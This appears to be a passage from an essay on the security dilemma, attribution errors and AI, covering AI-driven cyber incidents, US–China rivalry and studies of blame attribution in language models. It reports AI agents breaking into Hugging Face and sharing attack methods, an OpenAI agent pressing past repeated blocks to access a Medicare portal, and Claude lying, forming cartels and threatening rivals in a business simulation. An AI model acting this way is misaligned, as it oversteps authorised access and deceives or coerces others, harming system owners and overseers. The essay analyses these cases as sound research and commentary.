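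The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face gives some evidence for each side. The agents got in, and they used a hidden message board to share methods of attack. According to Anderson in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, this sharing let them succeed where they might otherwise have failed. Yet Hugging Face reported that its own AI was integral to detecting and investigating the intrusion, according to Scientific American.

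Anderson also cites a result from Anthropic that is mildly encouraging for defenders. Copies of a model that coordinated their search found about as many flaws as copies working separately, once the researchers adjusted for how much text each group processed. If finding flaws depends mostly on how much one spends, a defender can keep up by spending as much as the attacker. Anderson thinks coordination matters more in a real attack, where many copies can make more moves before anyone responds.

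Governments have concluded that defenders need AI too. In June 2026 the heads of the security agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States warned that AI could make security measures outdated within months. They said of adversaries' use of AI that "defenders must do the same" (quoted in SBS's *'Literally terrifying'*). This is sensible advice, but a rival that follows it will acquire the same tools.

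Larger dangers lie outside cybersecurity. Rendall and colleagues report fears that AI could help states or terrorists invent biological weapons, or find the submarines and mobile missile launchers on which nuclear retaliation depends. Some analysts also worry about a missile defence that lets nothing through. It would seem defensive, but it could leave a rival unable to retaliate and therefore safe to attack. The political scientist James Fearon responds that these methods could be defeated by countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. AI might also help a state hide or protect its nuclear forces.

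Attackers probably have the advantage for now against the many organisations that repair their systems slowly. Their advantage against a nuclear power's forces is much less certain, but as Rendall and colleagues note, even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to attack. AI's effect on the balance of power is also so hard to judge that both sides might go to war expecting to win, and one of them might not know that the other had already compromised its networks.

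### Where AI falls among Jervis's four situations

Most AI belongs in the top row of Jervis's table, where offensive and defensive forces look the same. *The Manhattan Trap* describes the civilian and military uses of general-purpose AI as nearly indistinguishable, and defensive and offensive uses are no easier to separate. The situation is doubly dangerous if attack also has the advantage over defence, which is still unsettled.

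Even if defence has the advantage, the size of an AI build-up is a poorer clue to intentions than the size of an army. A country may have ten times its rival's computing power because its companies have ten times as many customers.

A project to build superintelligence may be an exception. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that it would stand out from ordinary civilian AI, at least while it needed the very largest data centres. A rival could then tell that the project existed, but not whether the government behind it wanted to dominate others or feared that someone else would get superintelligence first. The paper assumes, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. On that assumption, the rival would have a reason to strike before the project finished, whatever the government's motive, so the situation would still be doubly dangerous.

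### Goals that change and capabilities that spread

Weapons have no goals, so a state that fears a rival's weapons only has to judge the people who command them. An AI agent's behaviour also depends on its training, which a developer can change without altering anything a rival could see.

Anderson describes a case in which training meant to protect Claude may have made it aggressive. Anthropic had trained Claude to resist adversarial agents. In Vending Bench Arena, a simulation in which models run competing businesses, Claude then lied, formed illegal cartels and threatened rivals. Anthropic attributed this to the combination of that training and some business-specific training, and the behaviour disappeared when the company left both out of Claude Opus 4.8's training.

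Retraining weakens the evidence that a rival can draw from an AI system's peaceful record. Mearsheimer argues that states cannot be sure what future governments will intend. The same problem applies to AI on a shorter timescale and with less notice, because elections and coups are usually public, while retraining may not be. If an agent does what its owner wants, though, retraining it is much like giving an army new orders, and the owner's intentions still matter most. Retraining makes more of a difference for an autonomous system, whose goals would be its own.

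An agent's goals can also change with its circumstances, without any retraining. Anderson argues that the agents at Hugging Face were dangerous because they pursued high scores so strongly in that setting, even if they carried no hidden aim from task to task. Good behaviour in one setting may therefore be weak evidence of good behaviour in another. But copies of a model tend to go wrong together. If one copy breaks into a network, that is stronger evidence that other copies in the same position will do the same than one captain's disobedience would be about the rest of a fleet.

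Capabilities can also spread by copying. A trained model is a set of numbers, called weights, and *The Manhattan Trap* warns that a spy who stole them could close a technological gap at minimal cost. An estimate of a rival's strength might therefore be wrong within a day. Rendall and colleagues report that some analysts find the risk of theft reassuring, because espionage would make any lead short-lived. But the leader might want to use its lead before losing it. If the leader's security were good enough to prevent theft, *The Manhattan Trap* predicts that rivals would consider military action instead.

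### The Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a website that reports statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent had been researching medical spending at the company's request, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), and it retrieved both public and non-public data.

On 10 September, OpenAI emailed the agency that runs the site about a "security vulnerability". OpenAI's security team wrote that the model had created and read back "a small test file" and that a review had found no evidence of access to patients' records. The company's public apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), describes models that accessed government websites "in ways they were not authorised to" during internal training and evaluation. OpenAI also said the model was for internal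 use and lacked the safeguards of its public products, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026).

Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, used stronger language. In the transcript *Press conference* (Prime Minister of Australia, 2026), he says an agent "infiltrated" a government website and, when it met repeated blocks, "didn't accept no for an answer". He called the situation "obviously unacceptable" and said the government would seek advice on whether anyone had committed an offence. He also said the agent had written files to an internal server, which investigators were still examining. This may well be the company's small test file. Albanese agreed there was no evidence of harm to any individual, and five days later he described OpenAI as constructive and open.

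The two accounts almost entirely agree about what happened but differ in how much importance they give it. Neither suggests that OpenAI wanted to harm Australia.

A journalist at the press conference asked whether a state was behind the intrusion. The question was reasonable, because a spy preparing a later attack might also read non-public files and leave a file behind to see whether it worked. The target was weak evidence against spying, since the site held spending statistics and no sensitive information, but a cautious spy might start somewhere unimportant. OpenAI settled the matter by saying who had sent the agent and what they had asked it to do.

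If Australian officials had detected the intrusion on the day it happened in June and asked OpenAI about it, the company could have denied it in good faith, and the officials might have concluded that it was lying. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs. The company then took about four more weeks to tell the agency. Albanese criticised the delay, and a hostile government might have taken it for concealment.

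Australia and the United States are allies, which must have made an innocent explanation easier to accept. If the agent had belonged to a Chinese company, the same files on the same server might have led to a different conclusion.

### The American and Chinese programmes

Many Americans who want their country to be the first to reach superintelligence describe the aim as protection. According to *The Manhattan Trap*, they argue that the United States must get there first to keep any adversary from gaining a decisive advantage over it, not to conquer others. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a healthy lead would also give the country time to make the technology safe.

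These reasons may sound different in Beijing, where officials could reasonably find American plans and statements about AI threatening. Rendall and colleagues think Aschenbrenner's plan assumes that the United States could either intimidate China into accepting its preferred safety rules or disarm it and overthrow its government with acceptable consequences. *The Manhattan Trap* quotes a 2024 essay in which Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", and cites such statements as a clear reason for China and Russia to worry. The Trump administration has since announced that it wants "global AI dominance", and in 2026 the president said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

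American policy has been less consistent than the slogans. Rendall and colleagues note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on advanced chips and has allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions. They take this as a sign that the government has not fully committed to a race. An observer in Beijing might agree, or might attribute the decisions to Nvidia's lobbying.

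China's leaders have spoken of cooperation. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed an international organisation for AI and warned that the technology could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. Many in Washington still believe that China is racing. Rendall and colleagues doubt it, because they see neither the secrecy of the nuclear arms race nor Chinese behaviour obviously aimed at reaching superintelligence first. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of these actors probably believe the story, while others may be exaggerating the threat. Technology companies do much of the lobbying, and they gain if the government treats their work as a contest it has to win.

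This is reasonable but not conclusive evidence that China is not racing. Rendall and colleagues limit their claim to what China does and says in public. Calls for cooperation are weak evidence, because a country that is behind would want the leader to slow down whether or not its own aims were peaceful.

The danger of a preventive war is probably small at present. Rendall and colleagues suggest that officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that neither country would lightly attack a nuclear power over what looks like harmless research. They think the danger could grow if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. An AI race could also turn the existing dispute over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, into a war.

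A spiral could begin well before that. Rendall and colleagues warn that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to start if the belief in a race takes hold. Americans who had expected China to race would then see this as proof that they had been right.

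## How people and states misread defensive moves

If China joined an AI race out of fear and an American took this as proof of ambition, the American would be explaining China's conduct by its character and overlooking its circumstances. Psychologists call an explanation of someone's behaviour an attribution. For more than fifty years they have studied how people choose between character and circumstances when explaining behaviour, and scholars of international relations have used their findings to explain why governments misread each other. Some of those findings have held up much better than others.

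### Errors of attribution

In 1977 the psychologist Lee Ross coined the term "fundamental attribution error" for the habit of explaining people's actions too much by their character and too little by their situation. Ross and two colleagues demonstrated it that year with a quiz game. A textbook from Lumen Learning describes a version in which one student wrote five questions about obscure things he knew and put them to another student, who could answer only one. Students who watched rated the questioner as significantly more intelligent, although he knew all the answers only because he had chosen the questions.

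People judge political conduct in the same way. Abbe (2026), in *Perceiving a Competitor*, a monograph for the US Army War College, reports that Americans who hear someone argue for a political position tend to think the speaker believes it, even when they know the speaker is being paid to argue for it. Abbe also blames this habit for a decision in Iraq in 2003. The occupation authority assumed that senior members of the Ba'ath Party must be loyal to Saddam Hussein, although people also join ruling parties to get promoted. It purged them, which made the transition much more difficult.

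Edward Jones and Richard Nisbett argued in 1972 that people attribute their own actions to "situational requirements" and the same actions in others to "stable personal dispositions". If this actor–observer asymmetry applies to governments, each will explain its own missiles by the threats it faces and its rival's missiles by the rival's ambition.

Hostile attribution is the error of reading an ambiguous act as meant to harm. It is more specific than overrating the role of character in someone's behavior, which can happen without suspecting malice, as when a person decides that a bad driver is careless. In an experiment around 1980, the psychologist Kenneth Dodge let schoolboys discover that another boy had spoiled a puzzle they were working on. When the other boy's intention was unclear, aggressive boys tended to respond as if he had done it on purpose, while less aggressive boys gave him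 the benefit of the doubt.

Psychologists use short stories to measure people's tendency to see hostility in what others do. *Automated scoring of the Ambiguous Intentions Hostility Questionnaire* (Lyu, Combs and colleagues, 2025) describes a test with 15 stories, in which the harm is deliberate in five, accidental in five and ambiguous in five. In one, the respondent walks past a group of teenagers and hears them laugh. The respondent explains why they laughed, rates how deliberate it was and describes how he or she would react. People who see hostility in such stories are more likely to behave aggressively. Researchers can give a language model the same kind of story.

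Jervis added two errors from diplomatic history. One is the assumption, which drives the spiral model, that one's own peaceful aims are obvious to everyone. In *Deterrence and Perception* (1982), he writes that leaders know how hard it is to read other governments but seldom suspect that those governments have trouble reading them. In 1907 and 1908, for example, President Theodore Roosevelt played up the tension between the United States and Japan, hoping Britain would restrain Japan. British officials instead concluded that Washington needed a warning, and a senior Foreign Office official was glad that Roosevelt had "such cool-headed people as the Japanese to deal with".

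Jervis thought every government should have an office that works out how the world looks to its rivals, and that every policy paper should include a section on how others would see the policy. Britain tried something similar during the Second World War, with some success.

The other error, which Jervis described in his 1976 book, is to see a rival's conduct as more centralised and planned than it is. A foreign government may seem to be following a single strategy when its navy, foreign ministry and arms manufacturers are pursuing separate aims. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the US Navy harassed Soviet submarines without authorisation. Jervis thinks this probably helped to convince Soviet leaders that the crisis was too dangerous to continue, although the White House had not intended to send that message. The harassment happened to have a calming effect, but a Soviet leader could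 also have taken it as the start of an attack.

### The central error in numbers

All of these errors can distort the observer's estimate of how often a security seeker would arm. An observer that overlooks its rival's circumstances, or assumes that the rival knows it faces no threat, will think that a security seeker has little reason to arm. An observer that sees a plan behind everything will overlook build-ups that come from habit or lobbying. Each will treat a build-up as stronger evidence of aggressive intent than it is.

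Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that its rival is an expansionist. Expansionists always build, and security seekers build half the time because they are frightened. The rival builds. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising an estimate in the light of new evidence, gives the chance that it is an expansionist:

0.1 × 1 / (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.1 / 0.55 ≈ 0.18

The observer must now choose its move for the next round. If a security seeker will show restraint in that round, the chance that the rival shows restraint equals the chance that it is a security seeker, which is 82%. That is above the two-thirds threshold of the assurance game, so the observer shows restraint.

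A second observer starts with the same 10% estimate but thinks that security seekers build only a tenth of the time:

0.1 × 1 / (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.1 / 0.19 ≈ 0.53

It estimates a 47% chance of restraint, so it builds. The two observers had the same opinion of the rival and saw the same event. They disagree only about what a frightened state does.

An observer can also make the opposite mistake by excusing its rival too readily. Suppose it initially puts the chance that its rival is aggressive at 30%. If security seekers build up half the time, seeing a build-up should raise that estimate to 46%, and the observer should build up too. If it wrongly thinks security seekers build up nine times in ten, its estimate hardly changes and it does not build up.

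| Initial estimate that the rival is an expansionist | How often the observer thinks security seekers build | Estimate after a build-up | Expected chance of restraint | Observer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% (correct) | 18% | 82% | Restrain |
| 10% | 10% | 53% | 47% | Build |
| 30% | 50% (correct) | 46% | 54% | Build |
| 30% | 90% | 32% | 68% | Restrain |

Assuming that security seekers hold back in the next round separates the effect of the misreading from other reasons to arm. If they kept building half the time, the chance of restraint in the first row would be only 41%, and the observer would build without making any mistake.

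In this example, the error also has to be fairly large to change the decision when the initial estimate is 10%, because the observer then builds only if it thinks security seekers build less than about 22% of the time. With an initial estimate of 18%, a much smaller error is enough, because an observer that thinks security seekers build 40% of the time instead of 50% will build. Attribution errors are therefore most dangerous between governments that already partly distrust each other.

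A misreading can also grow once the observer acts on it. Suppose the observer arms, which frightens security seekers enough that 80% of them would now build. The rival builds again. An observer that understood the effect of its own weapons would raise its estimate that the rival is aggressive from 18% to 22%. One that still thought only 10% of security seekers would build would go from 53% to 92%, and it would then take a great deal of evidence to change its mind.

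### What psychologists found when they checked

Textbooks long presented the actor–observer asymmetry as one of psychology's firmest results. In 2006 the psychologist Bertram Malle combined 173 studies from 113 articles and found almost no asymmetry. Malle, Knobe and Nelson, in *Actor–Observer Asymmetries in Explanations of Behavior* (2007), put the average effect between −0.015 and 0.095 standard deviations, depending on the method; psychologists conventionally call 0.2 small. When Malle corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results, the average fell to zero.

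That average combines two opposite effects. For negative events, people explained their own behaviour more by circumstances and other people's more by character. For positive events, they did the reverse. The result for negative events may not carry over to arms build-ups, because although a rival's build-up is bad news, the government that builds does not regard its own weapons as a failure or a misdeed.

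The effect was also larger, at 0.32, in the 20 studies that let people explain behaviour in their own words. In the ten of those that studied only people who knew each other well, it rose to 0.42. Jones and Nisbett had predicted that the effect would be smaller among such people. Rival governments are usually more like strangers. The asymmetry also tended to appear when the event was imaginary, which Malle and colleagues treat as a sign that the method produced it, and this is a reason for caution about surveys on imaginary wars.

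Malle and colleagues then ran six studies of their own and found no sign of the classic asymmetry, but they did find other differences between actors and observers. People explaining their own deliberate actions more often gave their reasons, while observers more often mentioned background causes such as upbringing or culture. When both gave reasons, actors tended to cite what they believed and observers what the actor wanted. A government might say that it bought missiles because its neighbour had moved troops to the border, while the neighbour might say that the government wanted a disputed province. Actors were also more likely to state a belief as a plain fact, such as "the border is exposed", where an observer might say "they think the border is exposed".

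These differences could also contribute to a spiral, because an explanation that mentions only what a rival wants leaves out what it fears. But Malle and colleagues studied ordinary behaviour and did not test whether the differences make anyone more suspicious.

The evidence for the fundamental attribution error has held up better, at least among Americans. Abbe reports that East Asian observers consider a wider range of explanations for behaviour. In covering murders, Chinese newspapers wrote more about the killer's situation, while American ones wrote more about personality and attitudes. In another study, Koreans predicting whether someone would be helpful considered both the person's past behaviour and the present situation, whereas Americans tended to disregard the situation. But a comparison of Americans and Chinese on 12 cognitive tasks found very few differences, so it would be a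 mistake to assume that the two groups think in fundamentally different ways. Abbe also acknowledges that when people have a good deal of freedom, their behaviour often reflects their preferences, and judging them by it may not be an error.

### Chinese and American views of each other

In *Perspective Taking and Security Dilemma Thinking* (2024), the political scientist Joshua Kertzer and his colleagues Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek used survey experiments to test whether people in rival countries misread defensive moves. They ran the experiments in China and the United States in 2016. They used two imaginary confrontations, one in the South China Sea and one in Hawaii, so that each country was closer to home in one of them.

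According to Abbe, both Americans and Chinese attributed their own side's actions to defensive motives and the other side's to offensive ones. Chinese respondents viewed American intentions much more negatively than Americans viewed Chinese intentions.

This is almost exactly what the spiral model predicts, but it does not show who was wrong. If Americans call an American move defensive and Chinese respondents call it offensive, at least one group is wrong or only partly right. The Americans might be judging their own side too favorably. The confrontations were imaginary, so there were no real motives to check the answers against.

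Culture does not seem to explain the pattern either. Americans have a stronger general habit of judging by character, so if that habit were responsible, they should have shown the asymmetry more strongly than the Chinese, but they showed it less. Existing beliefs about the other country probably had more influence. Abbe notes that American opinion of China has worsened since 2016, with 42% of Americans calling it an enemy in 2024, so Americans might now answer more like the Chinese respondents.

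The usual remedy for such misunderstandings is to look at the dispute from the other side. The Quincy Institute's *The Geopolitics of Empathy* recommends this because it is harder to change a rival's behaviour without understanding what caused it. Kertzer and his colleagues tried it by asking some respondents to consider the other side's perceptions before choosing a policy. Americans became more willing to answer a conciliatory step with one of their own. Chinese respondents became more inclined to escalate, because they saw the conciliatory step as a sign of weakness. In Jervis's terms, considering American perceptions made Chinese respondents treat the United States more like the expansionist state in the deterrence model.

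Other attempts have had mixed results. Abbe describes a simulated arms race with Canadian participants in which pairs who tried to understand each other's thinking reached peaceful outcomes more often, while pairs who felt more sympathy for each other reached them less often. A study of Chinese students found that considering a partner's point of view made them more generous when they were cooperating and less generous when they were competing. Perspective taking seems to strengthen whatever people already think of each other.

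Explaining the security dilemma to people may not do much to reduce their suspicion of a rival. Bell and Quek (2025), in *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, surveyed Americans and Chinese in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. They prompted respondents to consider four things that scholars expect to ease the dilemma: the difference between offensive and defensive weapons, trade between the two countries, nuclear weapons, and how each side's fears feed the other's. None of the prompts readily reduced the sense of threat. This does not refute Jervis's argument about distinguishability, since a short prompt is much weaker evidence than years of watching a rival build only fortifications.

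### How leaders judge intentions

Governments have better information than survey respondents, and their officials can correct one another. In *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo examined how governments use these advantages. The book draws on about 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports on three cases: British views of Germany in the 1930s, the Carter administration's views of the Soviet Union, and the Reagan administration's views of it at the end of the Cold War.

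Leaders and their intelligence agencies relied on different evidence. Leaders gave most weight to vivid information, especially their own impressions from meetings, and to information that fitted their existing theories. They sometimes ignored actions that required real sacrifice from the other side, which should have been stronger evidence. Intelligence agencies judged intentions largely by the rival's weapons, which they had the staff and expertise to count. An agency that judged AI this way would struggle, because AI capabilities are hard to measure and are weak evidence of motive.

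Chamberlain is the best-known example of a leader who trusted his own impressions. After meeting Hitler in September 1938, he wrote to his sister that Hitler could be relied upon to keep his word. Reagan also came to trust Mikhail Gorbachev partly through their meetings, and that judgement turned out well. In the Carter administration, Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, saw Soviet interventions in Africa as a strategy of expansion, while Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, found them much less alarming. Both men had access to the same intelligence, but they started from different beliefs.

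Yarhi-Milo's cases therefore support the view that leaders misuse evidence, but not that they always err towards suspicion. Chamberlain's mistake resembles that of the observer in the bottom row of the table, who thinks any reasonable state in the rival's position would behave as the rival does.

Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Jonathan Renshon found something similar in an experiment that asked serving members of Israel's parliament, the Knesset, about signals a state might send in a crisis. Costly signals did affect the politicians' judgements. How credible they found a signal depended more on their general outlook on foreign policy than on their military and political experience.

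Kertzer and three other colleagues found that group discussion did not remove such biases. In three large experiments, groups were as prone as individuals to several biases that make people more hawkish, including the tendency to see other people's actions as intentional. Giving a leader the final say or making the group more diverse made little difference. In a related experiment, groups started with a higher estimate of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and changed it less when they received new information. A cabinet that misjudges a rival at first may therefore take longer to correct the mistake than its members would alone.

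### Able Archer 83

In November 1983, NATO held an exercise called Able Archer 83 to rehearse the procedures for using nuclear weapons. Relations with the Soviet Union were very bad. A Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner in September, killing all 269 people on board, and new American missiles were about to arrive in West Germany. According to one account, Soviet leaders feared that the exercise was cover for a real attack and came close to striking first.

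There is good evidence that the Soviet government was looking for signs of an attack. In 1981 the KGB began an intelligence operation for this purpose, called RYaN, and its officers in London had instructions to count the lit windows at the Ministry of Defence. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer secretly working for Britain, said his colleagues passed on alarming reports they did not believe because Moscow had asked for them. Lit windows are poor evidence, because a ministry that is late with its budget may have nearly as many as one preparing for war.

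During the exercise, Soviet forces put some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. American analysts have never agreed on what this meant. An intelligence estimate of May 1984 concluded that Soviet leaders had not believed war was imminent. A 1990 review for the president, kept secret until 2015, concluded instead that the United States might have unintentionally put relations with the Soviet Union on a "hair trigger". The historian Simon Miles returned to the first view in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020). He uses records from the Soviet Union's allies to argue that Soviet-bloc intelligence was following the exercise closely and knew it was an exercise.

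The higher alert cannot settle the question, because armies have used exercises to disguise preparations for an attack, and a careful general might put some aircraft on alert during a large exercise even if he thought an attack very unlikely. The records that might show what Soviet leaders believed that week are mostly closed. Miles seems to have the stronger case on whether they were about to attack. That case is weaker against the broader claim that they feared the United States, since a government that felt safe would have had little reason to spend years counting windows for signs of war preparations.

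The case offers clearer evidence of a mistake on the American side. Reagan wrote in his memoirs that he was surprised to learn that many people at the top of the Soviet government were genuinely afraid of America. He had assumed everyone knew the United States would not start a war. Jervis had described this error a year before the exercise, and Reagan made it while presiding over a large military build-up.

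### The objection that suspicion is only caution

Much of what looks like bias could be sensible caution. Abbe summarises an argument from evolutionary psychology that people may have evolved to lean towards suspicion, because mistaking a hostile group for a friendly one can do far more harm than the reverse. Brian Rathbun, Caleb Pomeroy and Kertzer make a similar case in *Shooting from the Hip*. They used an experiment with time pressure, a survey of thinking styles, the writings of American officials during the Cold War and a case study of Reagan. They found that people who rely on intuition are more drawn to retaliation and standing firm, while careful thought tends to favour diplomacy. They call the intuitive response "ecologically rational", meaning that it suited the conditions in which humans evolved.

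The objection is right about many decisions to arm. When a surprise attack would be fatal, an observer may hold back only if it sees at least an eight-in-nine chance (about 89%) that the other side will show restraint. An observer that correctly puts that chance at 82% will then arm, just as the observer that puts it at 47% does.

But the two observers would behave differently after arming. The cautious one still thinks its rival is probably frightened, so it has reason to explain itself and to accept an arms limit that it can verify. It will also expect the rival to respond to its weapons. The observer that has misread its rival will take that response as confirmation that the rival is hostile, and will see any offer of limits as a trick. When Acheson said that only the guilty had reason to fear NATO, he drew a conclusion about Soviet motives that caution did not require.

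The surveys in China and the United States also asked about motives. A respondent can favour a strong defence and still think the other side is probably afraid. Half of what the surveys found was that people took a flattering view of their own side, and caution about a rival gives them no reason to do so. A cautious government would want to know how threatening it looked, because that would help it predict its rival's actions.

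A defender of the objection could reply that people do not neatly separate estimating a danger from deciding how to respond. Exaggerating a danger is quicker than working out probabilities and consequences, and may lead to the same action. This works well enough when the supposed danger does not react. A hiker who mistakes a stick for a snake loses only a few seconds. But a neighbour does react, so a false alarm can help to create the threat. Exaggeration makes sense only if false alarms do little harm, and between nuclear powers either a false alarm or a missed threat could be fatal.

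Built-in caution also doesn't explain disastrous cases of misplaced trust. Stalin was one of the most suspicious rulers in modern history, but in 1941 he dismissed many warnings that Germany was about to invade and suspected instead that Britain was trying to drag him into a war.

### What remains of the claim

There is good evidence that when two peoples already distrust each other, each tends to see its own military moves as defensive and the other's as offensive, even in response to the same kind of event. Malle's results rule out using the actor–observer asymmetry to support the broader claim that states misattribute hostile intent because of a universal human tendency to excuse oneself and blame others.

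This probably applies to governments as well as the public. Kertzer compared 162 pairs of experimental results from political elites and ordinary citizens and concluded that political scientists exaggerate the difference between them. Leaders of powerful states may judge threats less accurately than most people. Pomeroy, in *The Damocles Delusion*, found that a sense of their state's power makes people rely more on gut feelings and prior beliefs, which inflates the threats they perceive. If so, the United States and China cannot rely on their strength to help them judge each other more calmly.

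No one knows how often governments make the mistake, because historians often disagree about what the rival wanted. The best evidence is for the error of assuming that one's own peaceful aims are obvious, because a historian can establish it from one side's records alone. Roosevelt in 1907, Acheson in 1949 and Reagan in 1983 each left a record of how they assumed others saw the United States, and each overestimated how peaceful it seemed.

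## How language models judge motives and assign blame

Language models may have learned to excuse their own actions and suspect others' motives, because some of the people who wrote their training text did both. Researchers can look for these habits more easily in a model than in a government, because they can have the same model judge one event twice, as a participant and as an outsider.

### The same failure from two sides

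In *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) used 200 invented accounts of tasks that went wrong. In 100 of them, an AI agent had let down a human user. In the other 100, one agent had planned the work and another had carried it out. GPT-5.1 wrote the accounts so that the cause of each failure was unclear. For example, a program might have timed out because the network was slow or because the agent had configured it badly.

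Six models each read every account twice, once when told it was the agent responsible and once when told it was an outside reviewer. Everything else stayed the same. Each time, the model had to say whether the fault lay with the agent or with something outside it, such as a vague instruction.

The table gives the results for the 100 cases between agents. In the human pattern, the model blames circumstances when it is the agent and blames the agent when it is the reviewer.

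| Model | Human pattern | Reverse pattern | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 23% | 3% | 20 points |
| GPT-5 | 23% | 10% | 13 points |
| GPT-5-mini | 23% | 5% | 18 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31% | 8% | 23 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 29% | 3% | 26 points |
| QwQ-32B | 25% | 4% | 21 points |

The difference is a fairer measure than the first column because the cases are ambiguous, so a model may change its answer at random. A model that answered by coin toss would show the human pattern in 25% of cases, about as often as these models did, but it would also show the reverse pattern in 25%, making the difference zero. The difference therefore measures how much more often a model blames the agent when it is the reviewer than when it is the agent. GPT-5.1, for example, blamed the agent in 65 cases as the reviewer and in 45 as the agent. Even GPT-5's difference, the smallest, is unlikely to be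 due to chance. Its answer changed between roles in 33 cases, and coin tosses would split those cases that unevenly only about 4% of the time.

The difference was smaller for five of the six models when the other party was a human user. GPT-5.1 blamed the agent in both roles in 94 of those 100 cases, so it rarely blamed the user.

Li and colleagues treat the actor–observer asymmetry as well established in people, but Malle's review supports it mainly for negative events, such as a failed task. A model working for a government might not count that government's missiles as a negative event, so the asymmetry may not carry over to arms build-ups.

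If the asymmetry carried over, two rival governments could use copies of the same model and get opposite accounts of who was at fault from the same evidence. The effect would matter mostly where there was already some distrust. GPT-5.1 blamed circumstances in 55 cases as the agent and in 35 as the reviewer. Suppose it also thought that a security seeker would build 55% of the time in its own position but only 35% of the time in its rival's. If it initially put the chance that the rival was an expansionist at 18%, a build-up would raise that estimate to 39%. An even-handed judge, using 55% for both sides, would raise it to only 29%. Under the assurance game's two-thirds threshold, and assuming that security seekers hold back in the next round, the biased model would build and the even-handed one would not. Starting from 10%, both would hold back.

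The agents in that study judged written cases. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents instead shared the results of their own choices. Each agent picked one of nine places to look for food, where richer places carried a higher risk of predator attack, and the pair went to the midpoint of their two choices. Each agent then divided the credit or blame between itself and its partner on a scale from 0 to 1. People doing the same task claimed 0.081 more of the credit for successes than of the blame for failures. For the agents, which all ran on Llama-3.3-70B, the difference was 0.031.

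The agents' judgements of responsibility also had little to do with their behaviour. People who gave more weight to their partner's outcomes tended to be less self-serving when they assigned credit and blame. This link was weaker among the agents, and it disappeared once the researchers controlled for the difference between the partners' choices. If other models are like this one, their statements about who is to blame may be a poor guide to how they will treat a rival.

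### Training a model to argue with itself

Li and colleagues report that telling a model to be objective did not solve the problem and typically led to defensive justifications. They had more success training a small model, Qwen3-4B, to reason in three steps: give the explanation that suits its role, test that explanation against the evidence, and then settle on one answer.

The training required failures with a known cause. Li and colleagues used questions about company finances and databases, which a system answered by retrieving evidence and then reasoning from it. The reasoning agent was at fault if it answered wrongly despite having the necessary evidence, but if that evidence was missing, the fault lay elsewhere. The researchers rewarded the model for following the three steps, naming the right cause and getting the answer right.

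| | Two opposing roles | Three steps, no training | Three steps, with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human pattern, finance questions | 22.7% | 14.1% | 5.4% |
| Human pattern, database questions | 22.2% | 15.6% | 10.2% |
| Right cause, finance questions | 50.0% | 57.6% | 71.2% |
| Right cause, database questions | 35.4% | 45.8% | 61.4% |

The training also helped with the ambiguous cases between agents, which the model had not seen. The trained model showed the human pattern in 11 of these cases, compared with 29 for the original Qwen3-4B. It still gave different verdicts in different roles on 12.4% of the finance questions and 21.9% of the database questions, but most of those differences no longer followed the human pattern.

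Some of the original bias may have come from the model following its instructions, which in this part of the study told it to act as a defensive executor or a critical observer. The method would also be hard to apply to international politics, because nobody has thousands of real arms build-ups labelled with the true motive. An experimenter could invent examples, but the model would then learn the experimenter's beliefs about how often frightened states arm.

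### The motives of a whistleblower

An agent can blame another for a mistake without suspecting it of ill will. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, studied suspicion more directly. They used a story that Brotzeller and colleagues had earlier given to people, in which a doctor learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for services nobody provided. The doctor either keeps quiet or reports it to the clinic, the authorities or a newspaper. Readers then rate, from 1 to 6, how much the doctor acted out of duty, concern for others, self-interest or a wish to harm someone.

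Gemma 4 12B, an open model from Google, rated the whistleblower's motives more favorably than people did. When he reported the fraud, it rated his concern for others 0.87 to 1.16 points higher, his self-interest 0.87 to 1.24 points lower, and his wish to harm 0.47 to 0.97 points lower. Nine other models, including four recent Claude models, differed from people in the same direction, although one model's gap on the wish to harm was only 0.08. But when the doctor kept quiet, Gemma rated him lower than people did on duty and concern for others.

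The gap was wider when readers answered in their own words. In a similar story about misleading advice at an insurance company, 201 people explained why an employee had reported his colleagues or kept quiet. Between 8.5% and 16.3% of them, depending on what he did, mentioned a wish to harm or embarrass the colleagues. Such a wish appeared in 0 to 1% of Gemma's answers.

A model might detect malice but leave it out of its answer, perhaps because it was trained to be polite. To check, Wu and Shi examined Gemma's internal activity just before it answered. They had written four versions of a short text about each of 70 everyday events, one version per motive, and used these to find a pattern of activity that went with each motive. They could then use a measuring tool called a probe to see how strongly each pattern appeared when Gemma read about the doctor.

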